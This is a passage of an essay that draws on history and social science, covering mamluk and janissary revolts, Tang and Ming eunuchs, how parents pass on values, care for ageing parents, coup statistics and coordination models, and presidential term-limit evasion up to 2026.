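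Killing a sultan became a common way to replace him. Sultan Qutuz defeated the Mongols at Ayn Jalut in September 1260. But he disappointed several officers who had expected governorships, and they murdered him on the way home. One of them, Baybars, became sultan. The other officers swore loyalty to him only after he acknowledged their privileges.

Several sultans' sons lost power to soldiers their fathers had bought or commanded.

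| Son | Father | What the son did | What happened to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Mutawakkil | Al-Mu'tasim | Moved to seize a general's estates | Killed, 861 |
| Turan Shah | Al-Salih Ayyub | Planned to replace his father's officers | Killed, 1250 |
| Berke Khan | Baybars | Promoted his own men over his father's | Forced to abdicate, 1279 |
| Al-Ashraf Khalil | Qalawun | Had several leading officers strangled | Killed, 1293 |
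| Faraj | Barquq | Purged his father's mamluks | Deposed and killed, 1412 |

All five had threatened the soldiers, who may simply have been protecting themselves. But in the fifteenth century, sultans' sons often lost the throne before they had time to threaten anyone. Barsbay's son lasted about three months in 1438, Jaqmaq's about six weeks in 1453, and Inal's about four months in 1461.

In 1453, Jaqmaq's own mamluks fought for his son and lost to a coalition of mamluks whom earlier sultans had bought. Each group had trained together, and its members stood to lose their positions if another group took over. So soldiers sometimes did stay loyal to the heir of the sultan who had bought them, at least while it also benefited them, but they could not make the rest of the army do the same.

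A few mamluks even turned on the man who had raised them. Yalbugha al-Umari, whom Sultan al-Nasir Hasan had bought, overthrew and killed Hasan in 1361. Yalbugha then built his own force of mamluks and treated them so harshly that they rebelled in 1366, and a group of them hacked him to death.

Mamluks did sometimes accept a dynasty. Qalawun's descendants held the throne for most of the century after his death in 1290, though powerful officers controlled nearly all of them after 1341. Levanoni (1994), in *The Mamluk Conception of the Sultanate*, describes a long disagreement among historians about whether the mamluks meant the throne to be hereditary. Former slaves also took power in Iran. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *BARDA and BARDA-DĀRI* dates the first dynasties founded by Turkish military slaves there to the late tenth century.

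### The janissaries

From the fourteenth century, the Ottoman sultans raised a different kind of slave soldier. Every few years, officials took boys from Christian villages, mostly in the Balkans, and converted them to Islam. Many spent several years with Turkish farming families, learning the language and getting used to hard work, before joining the sultan's infantry, the *janissaries*. They lived in barracks and were not supposed to marry while they served.

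For about two centuries the Janissaries were among the best soldiers in Europe, though never perfectly obedient. They rioted over pay in 1446, and in 1512 they helped Selim I force his father off the throne. In 1622 they killed a sultan for the first time, the young Osman II, after hearing that he planned to replace them with a new army. They took part in deposing at least five more sultans before Mahmud II turned his artillery on their barracks in 1826 and abolished them.

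Yet the janissaries never put one of their own on the throne. When they rebelled against Mahmud in 1808, he had his brother killed, which left him the only man in the Ottoman family. The janissaries had nobody to replace him with, so they let him stay. They had learned to regard the family as the only possible rulers, as had nearly everyone else in the empire, so crowning anyone else would have been dangerous. Al-Salih's dynasty in Egypt had been much younger and divided by quarrels between its branches.

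The worst janissary revolts came after the original upbringing had begun to disappear. In the later sixteenth century, janissaries won the right to marry and to enrol their sons, and many took up trades. Their numbers rose from about 13,000 in 1567 to more than 37,000 in 1609, so most of the later rebels had not gone through the old training. The loss of that training could have caused the revolts, but so could the sultans' growing weakness and shortage of money. The revolts therefore don't establish that the training had worked while it lasted.

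### Short reigns and family land

If slave soldiers kept overthrowing rulers, reigns should have been shorter in the countries that used them. *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) compares how long monarchs ruled in Western Europe and the Islamic world. Reigns were of similar length in the eighth century, but European kings then began to rule longer than Muslim sultans, and the gap grew over time.

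Their explanation concerns rulers' dealings with landowners more than the disloyalty of soldiers. European kings got their armies from landowners, who could demand something in return and so gained ways to restrain a king without killing him. A sultan who imported his army did not need to bargain with local landowners. This gave him more freedom while he ruled, but it left his opponents few ways to restrain him except by removing him.

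The timing of the divergence fits this account, but the data cannot establish the cause, because slave armies were not randomly assigned to kingdoms and Europe and the Islamic world differed in many other ways. Rules of succession are one rival explanation. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) found that European monarchs were less likely to be deposed where the eldest son automatically inherited, perhaps because everyone knew whom to support next. In many Muslim states, several brothers or uncles had a claim to the throne.

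The mamluks' upbringing also did not stop them from caring about their children. *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt* (Blaydes, 2018) describes how they got around the ban on leaving land to their sons. An officer could return his land grant to the army office, buy the land from the treasury as private property, and turn it into a religious endowment with his family as its paid managers. The state rarely confiscated endowments because that would have offended religious scholars, many of whom lived on income from them.

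Two land surveys, from 1376 and 1480, show the extent of this. Many villages contained several kinds of land, so the table gives a range for each kind. The lower figure excludes these mixed villages, and the upper figure includes all their land. Areas are in feddans, each about 1.6 acres.

| Kind of land | 1376 | 1480 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants for service | 692,000–834,000 | 65,000–823,000 |
| Religious endowments | 76,000–143,000 | 162,000–806,000 |
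| The sultan's own land | 249,000–284,000 | 25,000–94,000 |
| Bureau that paid the sultan's mamluks | 2,000–4,000 | 336,000–394,000 |
| State treasury | None listed | 125,000–143,000 |

Endowments certainly grew, because even the lowest figure for 1480 is above the highest for 1376. About 500 villages consisted entirely of service grants in 1376. By 1480, roughly half of them were a mixture of grants and endowments, and another 18% had some endowment land and no grants. Large villages were more likely to become mixtures. Officers seem to have taken small pieces of valuable villages, which was probably easier than taking a whole one.

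Blaydes argues that this gradual loss of land weakened the state and helped the Ottomans conquer it in 1517. That is plausible, but by the same figures the bureau and the treasury together gained at least 457,000 feddans, far more than the sultan's own estates lost. Sultans evidently found other ways to keep control of land and pay their soldiers. Plague and the new Portuguese sea route to India also hurt Egypt's income, though Blaydes doubts that the great plague of the 1340s can explain changes decades later.

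### Servants who could not have children

Emperors in China and Byzantium guarded against family ambition even more strictly. They gave important offices to eunuchs, partly because eunuchs could not have sons to put on the throne. Many eunuchs had entered the palace as boys, so the emperor's household had also brought them up.

Late Tang China is the classic case of the plan failing. In 783, soldiers mutinied in the capital and drove out Emperor Dezong. His eunuchs stayed with him, so he rewarded them with command of the main palace army and made the arrangement permanent in 796. The choice must have seemed sensible, since generals with sons had nearly destroyed the dynasty a generation before.

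Within 25 years, eunuchs were choosing emperors. They reportedly murdered Xianzong in 820 and installed seven of the next eight emperors. In 835, Emperor Wenzong approved a plot to kill the leading eunuchs after luring them into a courtyard with a report of sweet dew on a pomegranate tree. One of them noticed armed men behind a curtain. The eunuchs carried Wenzong back into the palace and sent out their troops, who killed more than a thousand people, including the emperor's chief ministers.

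The eunuchs who controlled the Tang emperors never tried to found a dynasty, so the arrangement did prevent that. But they could make anyone they liked emperor, and many adopted sons, who inherited their connections and sometimes commanded troops. They also needed an emperor to rule through. In 903, the warlord Zhu Wen had hundreds of eunuchs killed. He murdered the emperor the following year and took the throne in 907.

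Elsewhere, eunuchs with great responsibilities often stayed subordinate. Narses, a Byzantine palace eunuch, conquered Italy for Justinian in the 550s and ran it for more than a decade without declaring himself independent. Chinese soldiers captured Zheng He when he was a boy, and he grew up in the household of the future Yongle emperor. From 1405 he led fleets carrying more than 20,000 men as far as East Africa, and he returned each time.

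The Ming dynasty (1368–1644), which Zheng He served, had thousands of eunuchs in its palaces, and some became very powerful. Wei Zhongxian practically ran the government in the 1620s, but a new emperor dismissed him within months of coming to the throne, and he killed himself. In 1461, a eunuch commander and his adopted son did try to seize the palace in Beijing, but other troops defeated them within a day.

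Ming eunuchs probably had no better characters than Tang eunuchs, since they had similar origins and similar reasons to want power. The most important difference seems to be that Tang eunuchs commanded the only strong army near the emperor, while any Ming eunuch who rebelled would have had to fight an army commanded by someone else. Narses and Zheng He are weak evidence, because their emperors had known them for years and chose them because they seemed trustworthy, and we remember them because they succeeded.

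The Egyptian ruler Kafur was partly loyal to his late master's family. A eunuch and former slave, he governed for about twenty years in the name of his master's two sons, and took the title for himself only after the second had died. He kept real power from the sons throughout, but he also kept Egypt together for them.

### What parents pass on

Parents have far more contact with a child than any sultan had with a young mamluk, so they might pass on their values more reliably. In *The Transmission of Political Values from Parent to Child* (1968), Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi tested whether parents pass on their political values, using a 1965 survey of 1,669 American high-school seniors and their parents.

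About three-quarters of the students shared their parents' religious denomination. Party support also carried over fairly well, with a correlation of 0.47. Opinions carried over less reliably, with correlations of 0.34 for whether the federal government should help to integrate schools and only about 0.12 for cynicism about politicians. Children repeatedly hear which party and church the family belongs to, but may never find out what their parents think about most other questions.

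Much of the resemblance had faded by 1973, when researchers interviewed the same families again. The children had moved away from their parents' party, and their own views on issues increasingly predicted which party they supported. They had left home and met other people, which the barracks in Cairo had been designed to prevent.

Economic attitudes show a similar pattern. *The Intergenerational Transmission of Risk and Trust Attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2012) used a large German survey that asked parents and their grown-up children how willing they were to take risks and how much they trusted other people. Children resembled their parents on both, but only modestly. They also resembled other people in their region, even when the researchers took their parents' attitudes into account, so parents are evidently not the only influence.

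Some of this resemblance comes from the genes parents pass on rather than from upbringing. Researchers often separate the two by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.6 on some attitude and fraternal twins at 0.4. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, the 0.2 difference comes from the half of those genes that only identical twins share, so all the genes together account for about 0.4 of the variation. The remaining 0.2 of the identical twins' correlation comes from growing up in the same home.

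Alford, Funk and Hibbing used this method in *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* (2005). They estimated that genes explained about half of the variation in how conservative American adults were, and the shared home only about a tenth. For identification with a party, genes explained 14% and the shared home 41%. So parents seem to have influenced which party their children identified with more than what political views they held. Identical twins may be treated more alike than fraternal ones, in which case these figures exaggerate the effect of genes.

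A mamluk was not genetically related to the sultan. If much of the resemblance between parents and children is genetic, ordinary families are a poor guide to how well someone else's child will absorb the values of the people training him.

### When parents depend on their children

Ageing often reverses the balance of power in a family. A parent who once decided when a child went to bed may later need that child to manage her money and help her wash. Nobody else sees most of what happens between them, and the parent may be unable or ashamed to complain.

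Most grown-up children give their ageing parents some help. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 58% of American adults with a parent aged 65 or over had helped one with errands, housework or repairs in the past year. Fewer had given money (28%) or helped with personal care such as washing or dressing (14%), partly because many of these parents did not need personal care. Parents gave financial help more often than they received it, with 61% of those who had grown-up children having given them some.

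Abuse is harder to measure. A British survey by O'Keeffe and colleagues (2007) found that 2.6% of people aged 66 and over had suffered abuse or neglect in the past year from family, close friends or care workers. Partners were responsible in about half of these cases. Yon and colleagues (2017) combined 52 studies from 28 countries and got a much higher figure, 15.7% of people aged 60 and over, but many of those studies counted milder acts or abuse by anyone. Psychological abuse was the most common kind (11.6%), and physical abuse was rarer (2.6%).

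The British survey left out people in care homes and those too confused to be interviewed, who are probably at greater risk. Cooper and colleagues (2009) therefore questioned 220 people in England who were looking after a relative with dementia. About half (52%) admitted some abusive behaviour in the past three months, mostly shouting or swearing, and a third did so often enough for the researchers to consider it serious. Only three people admitted any physical abuse. The carers included spouses as well as children, and some presumably admitted less than they had done.

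When a relative becomes almost helpless, carers are often bad-tempered but seem rarely to be violent. The carers' circumstances changed along with their power, since they were often exhausted and had little help. In the 1980s, the sociologist Karl Pillemer found that people who abused elderly relatives often depended on them for money or housing, so the common explanation that abusers take advantage of weakness doesn't fit some cases well.

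### Bargaining with an inheritance

Parents may keep some power by deciding who inherits. In *The Strategic Bequest Motive*, Bernheim, Shleifer and Summers (1985) proposed that parents use this power to buy their children's attention. A widow with $100,000 and two daughters might tell them that if one stops visiting, her half will go to the other. Each daughter will then keep visiting as long as she minds it less than losing $50,000.

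The threat works only if the widow would carry it out. With two daughters she can, because the money still goes to someone she loves. If she had only one, she would have to leave the money to a charity or a distant cousin, and a daughter who knew her mother would never do this could safely stay away.

The theory therefore predicts that wealth will bring a parent more attention from her children only if she has at least two and can leave the wealth to whomever she likes. The three economists found this pattern in a survey of retired Americans. Parents with more wealth to leave got more visits and phone calls, but not if they had only one child. Pensions, which stop at death, had no such effect.

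Maria Perozek (1998) later found that the result was not robust in newer data with more detail about the children and the family. Most American parents also divide their estates equally, as one would expect if they simply loved their children equally. Equal division is still consistent with the theory, because two daughters who both visit often enough would each get half.

King Lear gave up this kind of leverage when he handed over his kingdom while still alive. From the Middle Ages until the twentieth century, farming couples in much of central and northern Europe who passed the farm to a son often protected themselves with a written contract. It specified their room, the grain and firewood he owed them each year, and sometimes their right to a place by the stove. A neighbour or a court could check whether the son had delivered the firewood. Some of these couples may have trusted their sons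 completely and wanted protection only from a future daughter-in-law.

### Why most children help

Shared genes are a surprisingly poor explanation for looking after the old. According to *Hamilton's rule*, natural selection favours helping a relative if

*r·b* > *c*,

where *c* is what the help costs the helper in future offspring, *b* is how many more offspring the relative will have because of it, and *r* is how closely related the two are. It is one-half for a parent and child. (These letters have nothing to do with the *r* in the loyalty condition.) A father who feeds his baby may greatly increase its chances of having children one day. A daughter who nurses her 85-year-old mother increases *b* by about zero, unless the mother still helps with the grandchildren. Evolution gives parents a strong reason to care for children and gives children little direct reason to return it.

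Affection probably explains more of this loyalty, and it can outlast the purpose it evolved for. Silverstein and colleagues (2002) followed families in southern California from 1971 and found that children whose parents had spent more time with them as teenagers gave more support when the parents grew old. Even children whose parents had done little with them gave some support. Parents who spend time with teenagers may be more pleasant people in general, so we can't be sure that the time itself made the difference.

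Outside expectations also matter, and some governments enforce them. Since 1996, elderly people in Singapore have been able to ask a tribunal to make their children support them. The clearest sign that expectations matter comes from carers who share no genes with the person they look after and did not grow up in their house. In Japan, the eldest son's wife was long expected to care for his parents. In a 2001 government survey, 22.5% of the main carers of old people who needed help were sons- or daughters-in-law who lived with them, and nearly all of these were daughters-in-law. By 2022 the figure had fallen to 5.4%. Fewer old people lived with a married son by then, more women had jobs, and public insurance had begun to pay for professional care.

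## Why armed forces usually obey civilians

The officers who command a country's tanks could often arrest its government within hours. Slave soldiers in Samarra and Cairo repeatedly removed rulers, but most modern armies obey ministers who may have no military experience. Since 1950, Bolivia has had 23 coup attempts and Mexico none, though officers in both countries had weapons.

### How often soldiers try

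The most widely used count of coups is *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011). It defines a *coup attempt* as an open and illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the state to remove the country's leader, and counts it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. It lists 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (Zhu, 2024) uses a later version, which had reached 491 attempts and 245 successes by 2023.

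Coups are much rarer than they used to be. The six worst years of the 1960s had 86 attempts, or about 14 a year. There were 18 between 2003 and 2010, and about 34 in the 13 years after that. But coups have become more common again in Africa, with at least ten successes and seven failures from 2020 onwards, according to the news site Noon Post. Soldiers took power in Guinea-Bissau in November 2025, and Powell has provisionally listed an attempt in Niger in August 2026.

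Zhu's figures differ greatly by type of government. A *country-year* is one country observed for one year. In a *personalist* government, one leader controls the army and the succession.

| Government | Country-years | Attempts | Attempts per 100 country-years | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 638 | 110 | 17.2 | 48% |
| Personalist | 1,477 | 113 | 7.7 | 44% |
| Dominant party | 2,569 | 82 | 3.2 | 54% |
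| Monarchy | 1,056 | 25 | 2.4 | 56% |
| Democracy | 5,303 | 122 | 2.3 | 52% |
| Other | 322 | 39 | 12.1 | 54% |
| All | 11,365 | 491 | 4.3 | 50% |

Military governments face coup attempts more than seven times as often as democracies do. This doesn't show that military rule causes coups, because most military governments began with one, and the conditions that made it possible may still exist. Poverty is probably one of those conditions. John Londregan and Keith Poole estimated in 1990 that coups were 21 times as likely in the poorest countries as in the richest, and Zhu also found fewer attempts in richer countries.

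How rare coups seem depends on what we count. There are about 4.3 attempts per 100 country-years, or one every 23 years for an average country. But attempts are unevenly spread. A 2015 version of the data, described in *powell_thyne*, lists attempts in 96 countries, about half the countries in the world. If every country had run the average risk, more than 90% would have had an attempt by now. Ten countries account for 144 of the 491 attempts. If each country has 100 commanders whose troops could matter, and ten of them join each attempt, a given commander takes part in one about once in 230 years of service.

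The number of coups also depends on the definition. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* counts a wider range of events and lists 472 successful coups since 1945, nearly twice as many as Powell and Thyne. It also lists 281 conspiracies. Powell and Thyne exclude conspiracies because governments sometimes invent them to justify arrests, but a count without them misses some officers who wanted to rebel and never got the chance.

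### Professional soldiers and citizen soldiers

Samuel Huntington gave the best-known explanation for military obedience in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He argued that officers who have their own schools and standards come to see war as their profession and politics as outside it. He thought civilians should let officers run purely military matters, and that officers would in return serve any legitimate government. He contrasted this with filling the army with one party's supporters, who may stop obeying when another party wins.

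If Huntington is right, officers obey because of their values, and it shouldn't matter much whether anyone could stop them. But it is hard to know in advance which officers have those values. Huntington treated political neutrality as part of being professional, so critics complain that, by his definition, any army that seizes power was not professional enough.

President Salvador Allende of Chile had to make this judgement in 1973. The army was well trained and had kept out of government for four decades. In June, General Augusto Pinochet helped put down a revolt by a tank regiment. In August, Allende made Pinochet commander-in-chief on the advice of the outgoing commander, Carlos Prats, who thought him loyal. Pinochet helped to overthrow Allende 19 days later.

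Professional training can even encourage officers to take over. Alfred Stepan found that Brazil's war college taught officers about economic development and internal security as well as war. By 1964 many of them thought they could run the country better than the politicians, and the army then ran it for 21 years.

Morris Janowitz doubted that officers could remain so separate from politics. In *The Professional Soldier* (1960), he argued that an army is safer when its members share their society's values and keep their ties to it. A failed revolt in French Algeria gives his view some support. In April 1961, four retired generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up the colony. Many conscripts heard de Gaulle on their transistor radios forbidding them to help and refused to cooperate, and the revolt collapsed within five days.

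But ties to society can draw officers into its quarrels. Many Chilean officers came from the middle class, which had largely turned against Allende. Prats resigned soon after the wives of several generals demonstrated outside his house.

### Disobedience short of a coup

Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) makes fewer assumptions about officers' values. It treats civilians as the principal and the armed forces as their agent, who can *work*, by doing what the civilians want, or *shirk*, by doing what they prefer instead. Officers shirk more when they disagree more with civilians and when they are less likely to be punished. Feaver thought this explained why American commanders resisted President Clinton more openly than they had resisted his Cold War predecessors. They disagreed with him about more things and did not expect him to punish them.

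This is close to the loyalty condition for expert agents, and it works best for small acts of disobedience. It can't fully explain why generals don't seize power, because punishing a general usually requires other soldiers, and Feaver's model assumes those soldiers will obey.

Generals can get much of what they want without breaking the law. In 2009, President Obama asked for options on the war in Afghanistan. According to Bob Woodward's *Obama's Wars*, Obama complained that two of the four options he received were unrealistic and the other two were almost the same. Someone had also leaked the commander's confidential assessment, which warned that the war might fail without more troops. Obama sent 30,000 more troops. He may have thought this was right anyway, and generals are supposed to give frank advice, so it's hard to separate advice from pressure in this case.

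Concealment is easier to judge. President Trump ordered American troops out of Syria in 2018. James Jeffrey, a diplomat who served as his envoy for Syria, said in 2020 that his team had hidden from its superiors how many troops were still there. By contrast, Spanish officials who refused to carry out an order wrote to tell the king.

Coup data leave out all of this, as well as some much more forceful pressure. The military forced out the Argentine president's whole cabinet in 1959, but Powell and Thyne don't count this as a coup because he kept his own job. They also don't count the Thai general who publicly advised his prime minister to resign in 2008, because doing so was legal. So a country can go decades without a coup while its army decides many of the questions the army cares about.

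Ordinary soldiers have fewer ways to influence policy, but they can mutiny. *Mutiny in Africa, 1950–2018* (Schiel, Powell and Faulkner, 2020) found that mutinies rarely turn into coups, but that coups are more likely in the years after a mutiny.

### Joining the side that will win

Samuel Finer argued in *The Man on Horseback* (1962) that soldiers need both a motive and an opportunity to seize power. An army that wants to rule may still expect nobody to obey it. In March 1920, rebel troops took Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The army's leaders refused to fire on the rebels, but civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, workers all over Germany went on strike, and he gave up after four days.

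Zhu writes the choice as a simple condition. If *p* is the chance of success, *B* the benefit of success and *C* the cost of failure, plotters should act only if

p·B > (1 − p)·C.

If plotters would gain 10 from success and lose 30 from failure, they need at least a 75% chance of success. Zhu assumes that the gain (*B*) and the loss (*C*) are roughly equal, so that plotters wait for better than even odds. This can't be quite right, because if they did wait and judged the odds accurately, clearly more than half of all attempts would succeed, which is not the case.

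Still, the condition explains why the success rate is so similar in every type of government, even though the number of attempts varies so much. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that the success rate measures how much risk plotters will accept, and that we can learn little from it about the governments they attack. So a 50% success rate among those who try doesn't mean that a general in Norway would have a 50% chance.

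What determines *p*? In *Seizing Power*, Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a list of 471 attempts. He concluded that a coup is a *coordination game*, in which each officer wants to do whatever the others are going to do. It therefore differs from a battle, which the stronger side wins, and from an election, which the more popular side wins. According to a review on War on the Rocks, most officers told him they chose the side they expected to win, for their own sake and to keep their men out of a losing fight, and that their politics had little to do with the choice.

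Suppose a colonel hears that a coup has begun and has to choose.

| | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| He joins it | 4 (promotion) | −10 (prison or execution) |
| He stays loyal | −6 (dismissal or worse) | 0 (nothing changes) |

If he thinks the coup has a probability *q* of succeeding, joining gives him 4q − 10(1 − q) on average, and loyalty gives him −6q. Joining is better if *q* is above 50%. Now suppose he also has a conscience, and breaking his oath would feel as bad as losing *m*. He then joins only if

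q > (10 + m)/20.

A colonel with an *m* of 4 needs to be 70% sure of success. One with an *m* of 10 or more never joins.

This is why plotters rush to the radio station. Even a false announcement that the whole army supports the coup can become true if enough colonels believe it. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. Senior officers succeed more often than junior ones partly because other officers more readily believe that a general has the army behind him. Pinochet himself may have been following others. He later claimed to have planned the coup for more than a year, but others involved said he agreed to it only two days before, after the navy and air force had committed themselves.

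Officers may have given Singh flattering motives, for example saying they wanted to avoid bloodshed when they wanted a promotion. But few would falsely claim that they simply joined the side likely to win.

In the model, some commanders' values can also keep others obedient. Suppose a coup succeeds only if more than half of an army's 100 commanders join. Sixty have an *m* of at least 10, and the other 40 have no scruples. At most 40 would join, so any coup would fail, and the 40 have no reason to try. All 100 have clean records, but 40 obey only because the other 60 have scruples. If 15 of the principled commanders retire and unscrupulous ones replace them, 55 would be willing to join. A coup then becomes possible, but it happens only if enough of the 55 expect it to.

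An army could obey for decades even without principled commanders. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little, 2017) models officers who have seen a government survive earlier coup attempts. They may never rebel, however unhappy they become, because each expects the others not to. Years of obedience are therefore weak evidence about officers' values, and a single broadcast might end that obedience if it convinced officers that others would rebel.

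### Guards to watch the army

Rulers who don't trust their officers often set up a second armed force, such as a presidential guard or a militia. Political scientists call this *counterbalancing*. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed. Its sixteen case studies suggest that it works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, rather than by making it harder for different forces to coordinate. The guards know that a new ruler would probably disband or demote them, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* explains. They may therefore resist a coup to keep their jobs, even if they feel no loyalty to the president.

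A guard that makes coups fail should also deter them, but it may anger the army enough to cancel out the deterrent effect. *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (De Bruin, 2020) warns that resentment of such guards can provoke coup attempts. In Ghana, President Kwame Nkrumah gave his guard regiment better pay and equipment than the regular army. Soldiers and police overthrew him in 1966, and some of the officers listed the regiment among their grievances. The guard resisted for a few hours and then surrendered.

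The soldiers who guard a leader can also overthrow him. In Niger in 2023, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who commanded the presidential guard, overthrew the president. He said he had to because the government was losing the war against jihadists. The war then got worse, and on August 29, 2026, soldiers tried to overthrow him. According to *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026), they reportedly included junior officers and troops from the front, who bear most of the losses. Sources quoted in *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) said the presidential guard drove them back from the palace and retook an air base with Russian help.

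The guard thus removed one president and saved the next within about three years. Its own commander was now in power, so it had far more to lose. That is enough to explain the change, even if the guard was no more loyal than before.

### Returning to barracks

Soldiers who take power usually promise to give it back, and some do. After a coup in Mauritania in 2005, the junta barred members of the military from standing in the elections it had promised, and handed power to the winner in 2007. But in August 2008, the new president dismissed several commanders, including Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz, the head of the presidential guard, who had helped lead the 2005 coup. Abdel Aziz overthrew him the same day.

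Other juntas postpone elections. Guinea-Bissau's junta promised a one-year transition. ABC News' *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026) reports that, on the first anniversary of its coup, the junta put off elections until November 2028, saying that the technical and financial conditions for them were not in place. In Niger, Tchiani's term runs until at least 2030.

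Even so, military governments tend to be short-lived. Barbara Geddes found in 1999 that they had lasted about nine years on average, compared with about 15 for personalist governments and 23 for single-party ones. She argued that most officers care more about keeping the army united than about ruling. When ruling starts to divide them, they can return to the barracks and continue their careers, which a deposed party boss cannot do. Her explanation depends partly on officers' values, but also on their being able to give up power safely.

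What military rulers keep after giving up power depends on how strong they are when they leave. Argentina's junta lost the Falklands War and granted itself an amnesty before leaving power in 1983. The new Congress annulled the amnesty, and a court sentenced two former junta members to life in prison. But the army still had weapons, and after a mutiny in 1987, Congress stopped most of the remaining trials for many years.

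Chile's army kept much more when it left government. Pinochet remained its commander until 1998, eight years after he gave up the presidency, and elected presidents couldn't dismiss the heads of the armed forces until 2005. The armed forces also received 10% of the state copper company's export revenue under a law that Congress repealed only in 2019. In Myanmar, the generals wrote a constitution that gave them a quarter of the seats in parliament, enough to block any amendment. They allowed a civilian government from 2016, then took power back in 2021 after their party lost an election badly.

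In October 1988, Pinochet held a referendum on giving himself eight more years in power, and lost. That night, before the government had admitted defeat, the head of the air force told reporters that the opposition seemed to have won. Pinochet asked the junta for emergency powers, but the other commanders refused, and he could not stay in power without them. They may have respected the vote or doubted that their troops would fight to overturn it.

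## How often rulers give up power

Augusto Pinochet left the Chilean presidency in 1990, on the date his own constitution required, but you can't tell from the date alone that he had tried to stay.

A ruler who leaves "voluntarily" may be able to stay but prefer not to, may expect that an attempt to stay would fail, or may think it would succeed but accept the rule that ends his term. The reason matters to anyone deciding whether to give a subordinate power, because a ruler who leaves only for fear of failing might stay if he were stronger.

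Jerry Rawlings of Ghana left office on time in 2001. He later admitted that he had wanted to stay but had not tried because he knew it would never succeed. Few rulers are so frank, and their statements often leave their motives unclear. Haqqin.az's *Трамп обещал уйти* (2026) reports that President Trump told the New York Post he would leave when his term ended. He said he would love to run again, but that the wording of the law was very strict. He may accept the law or only see no way around it.

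### Presidents at the end of their terms

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) provides the best recent evidence. It covers 234 occasions since 2000, in 106 countries, when a president's last permitted term was due to end. About a third of the presidents tried to stay in office. Outside the strongest democracies, about half did. Two-thirds of the attempts succeeded.

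| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Asking a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor whom the president could control | 6 | 2 |
| Adopting a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delaying elections | 3 | 3 |

None of these presidents openly ignored the constitution's term limits, which is surprising because many of them ignored other parts of it. China's government routinely violates the constitution's promise of free speech and has never removed it, but when Xi Jinping wanted more than two terms, his party amended the constitution. Versteeg and colleagues explain that a government can argue about what free speech means, whereas everyone can see when a president has stayed past a term limit.

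Presidents who proposed abolishing term limits succeeded all 16 times, while those who asked for just one more term failed 11 times out of 15. This is probably because presidents with enough power to abolish the limits did so and weaker ones asked for less, not because asking for less made them more likely to fail.

Popular resistance defeated 12 of the 15 failed amendments. In Paraguay in 2017, President Horacio Cartes had the support of his own party and two opposition parties, and the Senate had approved the change. Protesters then set fire to the Congress building, and he dropped the amendment within weeks. Blaise Compaoré had ruled Burkina Faso for 27 years when protesters burned its parliament in 2014 and the army made him resign.

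Presidents who try to stay past their term limits may misjudge their chances because people who fear them pretend to support them. Trying to get around a term limit also gives scattered opponents the same grievance at the same time. Like officers deciding whether to join a coup, people are more willing to protest when they expect others to.

The president's own party stopped him in two cases, Zambia and Nigeria. A court did so only once, when Colombia's constitutional court refused Álvaro Uribe a third term in 2010. He stepped down, although some polls had put his approval at 90%. Courts more often helped the president, and they played some part in 30% of the successful attempts to stay in power. When Niger's constitutional court ruled against Mamadou Tandja in 2009, he replaced the judges and won three more years in a referendum, but soldiers overthrew him six months later.

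### Africa, and the cases of 2025 and 2026

The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2023, updated June 2024) sorts all 54 African countries into five groups. Leaders had evaded a two-term limit in 14 countries and upheld it in 18. Coups had disrupted the constitutions of another eight since 2015, eight had no such limit, and in six no president had yet reached it.

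Ten of the 14 evaders had come to power through a coup, a civil conflict or the army's support. This suggests selection, since someone who broke the rules to gain power may be more willing to break them to keep it. But the centre gives no comparable figure for the 18 countries that upheld their limits. Rawlings and Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz of Mauritania had each led two coups, yet both left the presidency on time, Abdel Aziz in 2019. In the worldwide data, leaders who first won power in elections made 46 of the 60 attempts to stay in power.

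*Overstaying Their Welcome*, a Freedom House report (Grothe and Vaughan, 2026), counts at least 36 countries whose current heads of state have changed the rules on how long they can stay in office or benefited from such a change. In 2025 alone, the presidents of Cameroon, Chad, Côte d'Ivoire, Djibouti, El Salvador and Guinea-Bissau cleared the way to stay longer. El Salvador abolished term limits, and *Bukele Seeks Third Term in February Facing No Opposition* (Colón and Ramazzini, 2026) reports that President Nayib Bukele is now running again.

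Other rulers keep the term limit but find a way around it. In July 2026, Zimbabwe lengthened the presidential term from five years to seven, which moved the end of Emmerson Mnangagwa's last term from 2028 to 2030 (The Zimbabwean, *Mnangagwa signs law extending his rule to 2030, scrapping direct presidential vote*, 2026). In Serbia, Aleksandar Vučić could not seek a third term as president, so he resigned in September 2026 to run for prime minister (The News International, *Serbia’s Aleksandar Vučić quits presidency in bid to become prime minister*, 2026). Vladimir Putin moved from president to prime minister in 2008 and returned to the presidency four years later.

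Some rulers still fail to extend their time in office. Senegal's Constitutional Council blocked President Macky Sall's attempt to postpone the February 2024 election, and the country voted in March. This is a second case of a court succeeding, though Sall also faced strong public opposition.

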